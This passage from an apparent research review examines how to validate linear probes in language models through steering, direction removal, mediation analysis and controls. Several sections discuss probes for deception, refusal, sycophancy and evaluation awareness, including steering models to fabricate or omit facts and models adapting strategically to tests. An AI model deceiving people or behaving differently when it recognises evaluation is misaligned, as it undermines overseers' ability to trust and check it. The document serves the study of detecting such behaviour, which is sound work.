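Luikham concludes that instructed directions are better for steering, whereas spontaneous directions were better for detection. The steering results clearly support this for fabrication. For omission, the two directions did about equally well on instructed prompts, and the spontaneous direction did better on spontaneous ones. Six random directions left the fabrication score on spontaneous prompts between 3.9 and 7.3, so the large increases aren't a general effect of disturbing the model.

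Both asymmetries could have the same cause. If the instructed direction contains a representation of the instruction to deceive, adding the direction should make the model deceive in almost any scenario. That component would also make the direction worse at detecting deception that nobody requested. Steering could therefore succeed across settings with or without a shared concept of deception.

### A concept's own probe against other probes

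Researchers can also test whether a probe is specific by comparing how well it and other probes predict the same outcome. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, did this for language models' ratings of their own states. They built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models, using responses in which the model adopted opposite roles, such as happy and sad. During 100 conversations per model, they asked the model to rate each state from 0 to 9 and read all four probes at the token where its answer begins.

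The rating was most strongly associated with its own concept's probe in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and concept, compared with the 8 expected from picking one of four probes at random. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, a rise of one standard deviation in the interest probe went with a rise of 0.77 standard deviations in the wellbeing rating, compared with 0.10 for the wellbeing probe. On average, the association with the concept's own probe was 0.08 below that with the strongest other probe. This comparison favors the other probes, because the strongest of three has an advantage by chance. When the researchers shuffled the probes among concepts to account for this, the real assignment did significantly better (p = 0.013), so the ratings are slightly specific to their own concepts.

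Overlap between the probes explains little of this. The cosines between probes ranged from −0.45 to 0.54, and the correlations between their readings from −0.85 to 0.79. Across the 96 pairings of a rating with another concept's probe, the cosine explained about 3% of the variance in the strength of the association, and the correlation explained about 11%. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that the problem lies in how the models produce ratings. They also acknowledge that a probe at this token may partly detect the number the model is about to give, which could link any probe to any rating.

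### Shared concept, shared confound or separate concepts

All four measures can suggest that two probes detect the same concept when they don't. For example, the directions (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) detect unrelated concepts but share a confound in the third coordinate. With equal, independent noise in every coordinate, their cosine and the correlation within each group are both 0.9. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, each probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on the other's contrast set. Pushing activations along one direction changes the other probe's reading by 90% as much as an equal push along that probe's own direction. Only prompts that vary the confound separately reveal the difference. On these prompts, each probe's AUROC for the other concept falls to 0.5, and directions rebuilt from them have a cosine of 0.

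| Measure | Shared concept | Shared confound | Separate concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Stays high in directions rebuilt from crossed prompts | High at first, near chance after rebuilding | Near chance |
| Correlation of readings | High even among texts with the same format, length and source | High only when the confound varies | Near that of random directions |
| Transfer | Works on crossed prompts, perhaps better in one direction | Works only while the confound is present | Fails, though each probe works on new data of its own kind |
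| Intervention | Moves the other reading in later layers more than random directions do | Does the same, but mainly by moving the confound | Moves the other reading no more than random directions do |

Two concepts can also overlap only in part, and Luikham's results suggest that these two do. The cosines are well above chance but far from 1, and both probes transfer. The type of setting doesn't explain the resemblance, but the mismatch between the stated fact and the response might explain some of it. One could test this with responses that contradict the fact without deceiving anyone, for example when the user asks for an obviously false answer as a joke. If both probes give these responses high readings, at least part of what they share is the mismatch.

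## Testing whether the model uses the direction a probe finds

Two deception probes can agree and still detect something the model doesn't use to produce its answers. To test whether the model uses a direction, researchers intervene on the activations and measure the model's behaviour rather than another probe's output. They either add a multiple of a unit vector u to the activation h (steering, h′ = h + αu) or subtract the component of h along u (removal, h′ = h − (h·u)u). Steering tests whether adding the direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and removal tests whether the behaviour depends on it. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) extends removal to several directions at once. If the directions are the rows of a matrix V, then h′ = h − Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹Vh has no component along any of them.

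### Probe accuracy and performance

If models used what a probe detects, one might expect models with higher probe scores to do better on related tasks. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this for grammar in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. It used three types of probe that reconstruct which word in a sentence depends on which, and measured task performance on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, a model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

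None of the three probes' scores significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. For the standard probe, the adjusted R² was 0.049 (p = 0.117), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. With 32 models, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.1 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Among 13 grammatical phenomena, only agreement between words like "herself" and their antecedents showed a significant relationship. That result may be spurious, because a control probe trained on similarity between word meanings also predicted accuracy on one phenomenon, irregular word forms.

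Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the probe found the one link that matters for a sentence pair, such as that from subject to verb. On three of four difficult sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40–60% of pairs in most models. They would agree on 50% by chance if either were right half the time. The study shows that probe accuracy is a poor guide to performance, but because it made no interventions, it doesn't show that the models ignore syntax. A model could use a representation of the link that the probe doesn't detect.

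### Steering and its controls

Probes with similar accuracy can also find directions that affect behaviour differently. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compares a probe for eagerness to use tools with one for willingness to take risks. Their R² values were 0.792 and 0.795, and their steering vectors had similar lengths. Adding the tool-use vector increased the behaviour by 0.39 standard deviations, but adding the risk vector never increased it. The paper concludes that the risk direction accompanies the behaviour but doesn't cause it.

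But steering can also fail because its effect fades in later layers. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer changed the probe reading there, but the change disappeared within a few layers and the model behaved as before. Steering across a range of layers produced a change that lasted to the output. The paper attributes the fading to self-repair, in which later layers undo a disturbance.

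Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, shows which controls a steering experiment needs. Jisun built mean-difference directions in three models for two aspects of empathy, sharing someone's feelings and showing that one understands them. A classifier scored the models' replies from 0 to 2 on each aspect. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the shared-feelings direction raised the shared-feelings score by 0.29, about 26% of the natural gap between replies to emotional and neutral prompts. The gain was 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.05 in Gemma-2-9B.

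Twelve random directions of the same length raised Qwen's score by only 0.016 on average, and none raised it as much as the real direction did. Equal length matters because adding a shorter direction would be expected to change the text less. In another comparison, Jisun scaled each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which made the random directions shorter. This may explain why they changed the text much less.

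A related concept is a stricter control than a random direction. Adding the understanding direction did not raise the shared-feelings score in any model, so the effect in Qwen and Llama is specific to the shared-feelings direction. A check on general performance is also necessary, because a score computed on repetitive text is weak evidence about empathy. At one layer of Gemma, the strongest steering reduced the share of distinct tokens to 0.13, compared with about 0.8 in coherent replies.

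Steering with the understanding direction had no measurable effect on the understanding score. To check whether the classifier could have detected an effect, Jisun wrote 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in how much understanding they showed. The classifier could not reliably tell the replies in each pair apart (p = 0.16), so Jisun calls the effect "unmeasurable" rather than absent. Sahoo and colleagues' steering test would have needed a similar check.

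A steering experiment can succeed because the added direction works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that intervening on a subspace can activate an otherwise dormant pathway, which changes the output as if a feature had changed. Steering also carries over any confound in the direction, as may have happened with Luikham's instructed deception direction.

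### Amnesic probing

Removing a direction avoids adding anything artificial to the activations. The method goes back to *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), a study of which grammatical properties the language model BERT uses to predict words. The researchers trained a linear probe for a property, projected out the probe's directions, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this procedure, called iterative nullspace projection, until no probe did noticeably better than always choosing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer.

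The table shows last-layer results when the word to be predicted was visible in the input. Without removal, BERT predicted it correctly about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
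| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance for the task. This is weak evidence because they tested only six properties, and a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant. Their result for phrase boundaries is more convincing. Probes found the boundaries with over 83% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet removing the boundary information didn't reduce the model's word-prediction accuracy.

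### When removal has no effect

A null result like this could mean that the model doesn't use the property, or that the information is still in the activation. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the activation contains a yes-or-no fact y twice, h = (y, y), and a probe reads only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). If the model uses the second copy, its behaviour doesn't change, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use y.

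In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) found that BERT encodes syntax redundantly. They estimated that the two halves of an activation contain 2.2 and 2.6 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits) about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, while the whole activation contains only 2.7. They then trained probes with random parts of the activation hidden, which forces a probe to use every copy of the information. Changing activations with these probes affected BERT's predictions more than changing them with ordinary probes. With the new probes, they also found that a question-answering version of BERT uses syntax, although an earlier study had found no such use.

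The simplest way to check that a removal is complete is to train a new probe afterwards. Jiang did this in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After one direction was removed, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 cases. On two of the tasks, removing one direction reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9%, but the effect was small because the removal was incomplete. Repeated removal reduced their above-chance accuracy by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%.

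For a concept with two values, removing the mean difference μ₊ − μ₋ is enough to remove all linear information about the concept from the data used to compute it. The removal always makes the two class means equal, so a logistic probe retrained on the same examples learns nothing, as in Sahoo and colleagues' regression. In the two-copy example, the mean difference is proportional to (1, 1), and removing it leaves (0, 0). Jiang's conclusion that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity is therefore right for the weights of a logistic probe but too general.

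Removing a direction from one layer can leave the information there in a nonlinear form, and later layers can make it linear again. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes at later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Removing the direction at every layer, as Jisun did, makes this recovery harder.

### When removal does damage

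A fall in performance is also ambiguous, because removing directions can damage other information. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one mean difference per class, and LEACE removes all linear information about a property while changing the activations as little as possible. Each cell gives word accuracy after the targeted removal, then after removing the same number of random directions.

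| Property | Iterative nullspace projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. With the newer methods, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal, but much less than in the original results. BERT seems to use these properties, though most of the drop to 7% for grammatical relations came from general damage to the activations.

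Even precise removal of a property also removes anything that correlates with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for every property except grammatical relation and, by a small margin, fine-grained part of speech. This suggests that the missing property accounts for most of the drop in accuracy, but the researchers acknowledge that the retrained layer could also use the labels to compensate for other damage.

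Removal can also push activations outside their normal range. In the earlier example based on Gemma, a constant vector adds about 5 to every reading of a concept, while thinking about the concept adds only 3. Setting the reading to zero therefore disturbs all activations, including those unrelated to the concept. Setting it to its average r̄ avoids this:

h′ = h − (h·u − r̄)u

Removing random directions of equal length is a weak control because activations usually vary little along them, so removing them has little effect. Jiang therefore also removed random directions along which activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction. This reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4%, so the larger losses from removing the probe's direction were specific to that direction. In one pretrained model, activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random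 one, so that model's null result is uninformative.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) combines completeness and selectivity into one score, called reliability. Completeness (C) measures how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity (S) measures how well it leaves other properties unchanged. Reliability is their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S). An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is 0.

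### The necessity check for safety probes

Safety researchers often validate a probe only by testing whether it detects a behaviour and can steer it. Experiments published in 2026 added a "necessity check", which removes the probe's direction, for refusal and sycophancy probes in four model families. The author reports that every probe detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91 and could steer it, but the results list an AUROC of 0.49 for one Mistral probe. The table shows whether removing each direction reduced the behaviour.

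| Model and behaviour | Mean difference | Logistic regression | Cosine with corrected mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Yes | Yes | At least 0.92 |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Yes | No | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2, refusal | No, rose by 3 points | Yes | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | No | Not at 3 of 4 training checkpoints | 0.12 |

The author blames confounds for the failures of the mean difference. The corrected version first removes the direction along which activations vary most within each class. Removing this corrected direction lowered refusal by 17 points in Gemma-2. The two-coordinate example of concept and format shows how a confound could cause the failures. Removing the confounded direction (1, 3) turns a prompt with both properties into (0, 0), but turns a concept-only prompt (1, 0) into (0.9, −0.3), which keeps nine tenths of the concept. A format-only prompt (0, 3)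 becomes (−0.9, 0.3), so removal can also shift the concept coordinate where the concept was absent. This might explain why removing the uncorrected direction increased Gemma's refusals.

Llama's sycophancy result has the opposite pattern, in that removing the logistic direction had no effect. This would be expected if the information were redundant and the logistic probe captured only part of it. In both cases, removing another direction at the same layer reduced the behaviour, so a removal that doesn't reduce the behaviour is evidence about that direction, not about the concept.

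The resulting protocol uses the ordinary mean difference if its cosine with the corrected one is at least 0.80, and the corrected one otherwise. It accepts the direction if the confidence interval for the change in behaviour excludes zero. It accepted 17 of 22 combinations and rejected 5, and the author calls all 22 decisions correct. But the author chose the threshold on the same data and judged the decisions by the same kind of removal. The protocol also doesn't require a retrained probe to fail or random directions to do less damage.

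### Separating the model's contribution from the probe's

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a particular route. Jin and Rinard (2024) used it in *Latent Causal Probing* to separate what a model has learned from what a probe learns by itself. They trained a language model on programs that move a robot around a grid, showing it only the first and last states. Probes then predicted the states in between from the model's activations. A probe could do this even if the model didn't represent those states, by reading the commands from the activations and learning to execute them.

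To measure this, Jin and Rinard relabelled the states as if the movement commands had swapped meanings, with "turn right" making the robot turn left, for example. They trained new probes on the same activations and computed

model's contribution = accuracy with true rules − accuracy with swapped rules

The swapped rules are as hard to learn as the real ones, but the model was never trained on them. This makes them a fairer control than Hewitt and Liang's random word labels, which can be easier or harder to learn than the real task.

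For program lengths the model had seen in training, the best probe was about 51% accurate, and 15 of those points came from the model. For other lengths, its accuracy was higher, at about 58%, but only 7 points came from the model. The method requires an equally plausible alternative world, which is hard to define for parts of speech or deception. It also doesn't test whether the model uses the states when it writes a program.

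Mediation can measure use as well. Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *Knocked Off Course*, studied three models that steer a robot to follow a person. When something turned the robot sharply, probes could usually read the direction of the turn from the models' activations. The researchers replayed each event with the turn mirrored and measured the change D in the model's next steering command. They then copied only the component along the probe's direction from the mirrored run into the original and measured the change Δ. Over all events e, the share of the effect that this component carries is

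M = Σ sign(Dₑ)Δₑ / Σ |Dₑ|

If mirroring changes two commands by 10° and −8°, and the copied component changes them by 0.5° and −0.4°, M is 0.9/18, or 5%. The measured M was only a few percent. The positive control copied the activations at all positions, and the null used random directions of equal length. The direction of the turn would have been useful information, because a simple controller given that direction found the person again more often than one that guessed.

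### Features that feed the probe and features that feed the output

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) traces the computations behind a probe's score. The researchers replaced the MLPs of two small models with transcoders, which approximate an MLP's output using a small number of active features. For each prompt, they identified the features that contribute to the probe's score and those that contribute to the next token, then removed each group. The table gives the probe's score and how often the next token changed.

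| Features removed | Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 41.9 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Those feeding only the probe | 41.3, 0% | 29.8, 25% | −0.10, 0% | 0.11, 0% |
| Those feeding only the output | 101.8, 100% | 41.8, 100% | 0.43, 100% | 0.09, 100% |
| Those feeding both | 36.5, 38% | 2.9, 67% | 0.67, 78% | 0.08, 17% |

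Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" rely on separate circuits. The toxicity results support only a partial separation. In Gemma, removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score even more than removing the probe-only features, and it changed the next token in 38% of prompts. For truthfulness in Llama, there is no such separation, because removing the probe-only features had no effect on the probe.

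Some of the result is also unsurprising, because the probe-only group excludes every feature that the method had traced to the next token. We would therefore expect removing the group to leave that token unchanged. A representation of toxicity might still affect the model several tokens later, for example by changing whether it refuses, and the next-token test would miss this.

### Evaluation awareness in activations, words and steering

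Heidari and colleagues compared their evaluation-awareness probes with what the models wrote. Six models answered 1,000 prompts from MASK three times each, and GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to a test). At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. The rank correlation between the probe's output and this score stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model. In four of the six models, the highest correlation for the probe was lower than the highest for random directions.

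The researchers interpret this as a gap between what models represent and what they express. But a rank correlation can't be large when nearly all scores are tied. If a share p of answers scores above 0, even a probe that ranks all of them first reaches a correlation of only about √(3p(1 − p)). This is 0.38 when p is 5%, and 0.07 for Nemotron, where p was 0.17%. The highest correlation was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B. That is about half the maximum possible for that model if each answer counts separately, though random directions reached 0.134. Using AUROC would have avoided the limit caused by ties.

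Steering towards evaluation made the models mention it more. The average score rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, while Qwen3-32B often returned empty answers. At the strongest setting, the added vector was as long as an average activation. The study describes random-direction baselines for the AUROC and the correlations but not for steering, so some of the rise could come from the size of the added vector rather than its direction. The direction also comes from prompts that contain the words "AI evaluator", so adding it may simply make the model more likely to write about evaluators.

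Steering the opposite way couldn't show much, because the scores were already close to zero. A better test of whether the model uses the direction would be to remove it in a setting where the model often mentions being tested, or where its behaviour changes when it recognises a test.

### Controls that turn a correlation into evidence of use

| Result | Explanation other than use | Control |
|---|---|---|
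| Steering changes the behaviour | Any push of that size would | Random directions of equal length, and a check that the text stays coherent |
| Steering changes the behaviour | The direction contains a confound | Directions for related concepts, and a direction rebuilt from crossed prompts |
| Removal changes the behaviour | General damage | Random directions with equal variance, and performance on unrelated tasks |
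| Removal changes the behaviour | Loss of a correlated property | Restoring only the concept |
| Removal has no effect | The information is still there | A new probe trained after removal, at the same layer and later ones |
| Neither has an effect | The behavioural measure is too insensitive | A known difference of the expected size |

The evidence that a model uses a direction is strongest when steering and removal both work and these controls rule out other explanations. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues nearly meet the standard for removal with coarse part of speech in BERT. After mean projection, a new probe did worse than always guessing the most common label. Random removal had almost no effect, and restoring the labels brought accuracy back. The necessity check and Heidari and colleagues' steering experiment rule out fewer alternatives, so they provide weaker evidence that models use the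 probed directions for refusal, sycophancy or evaluation awareness.
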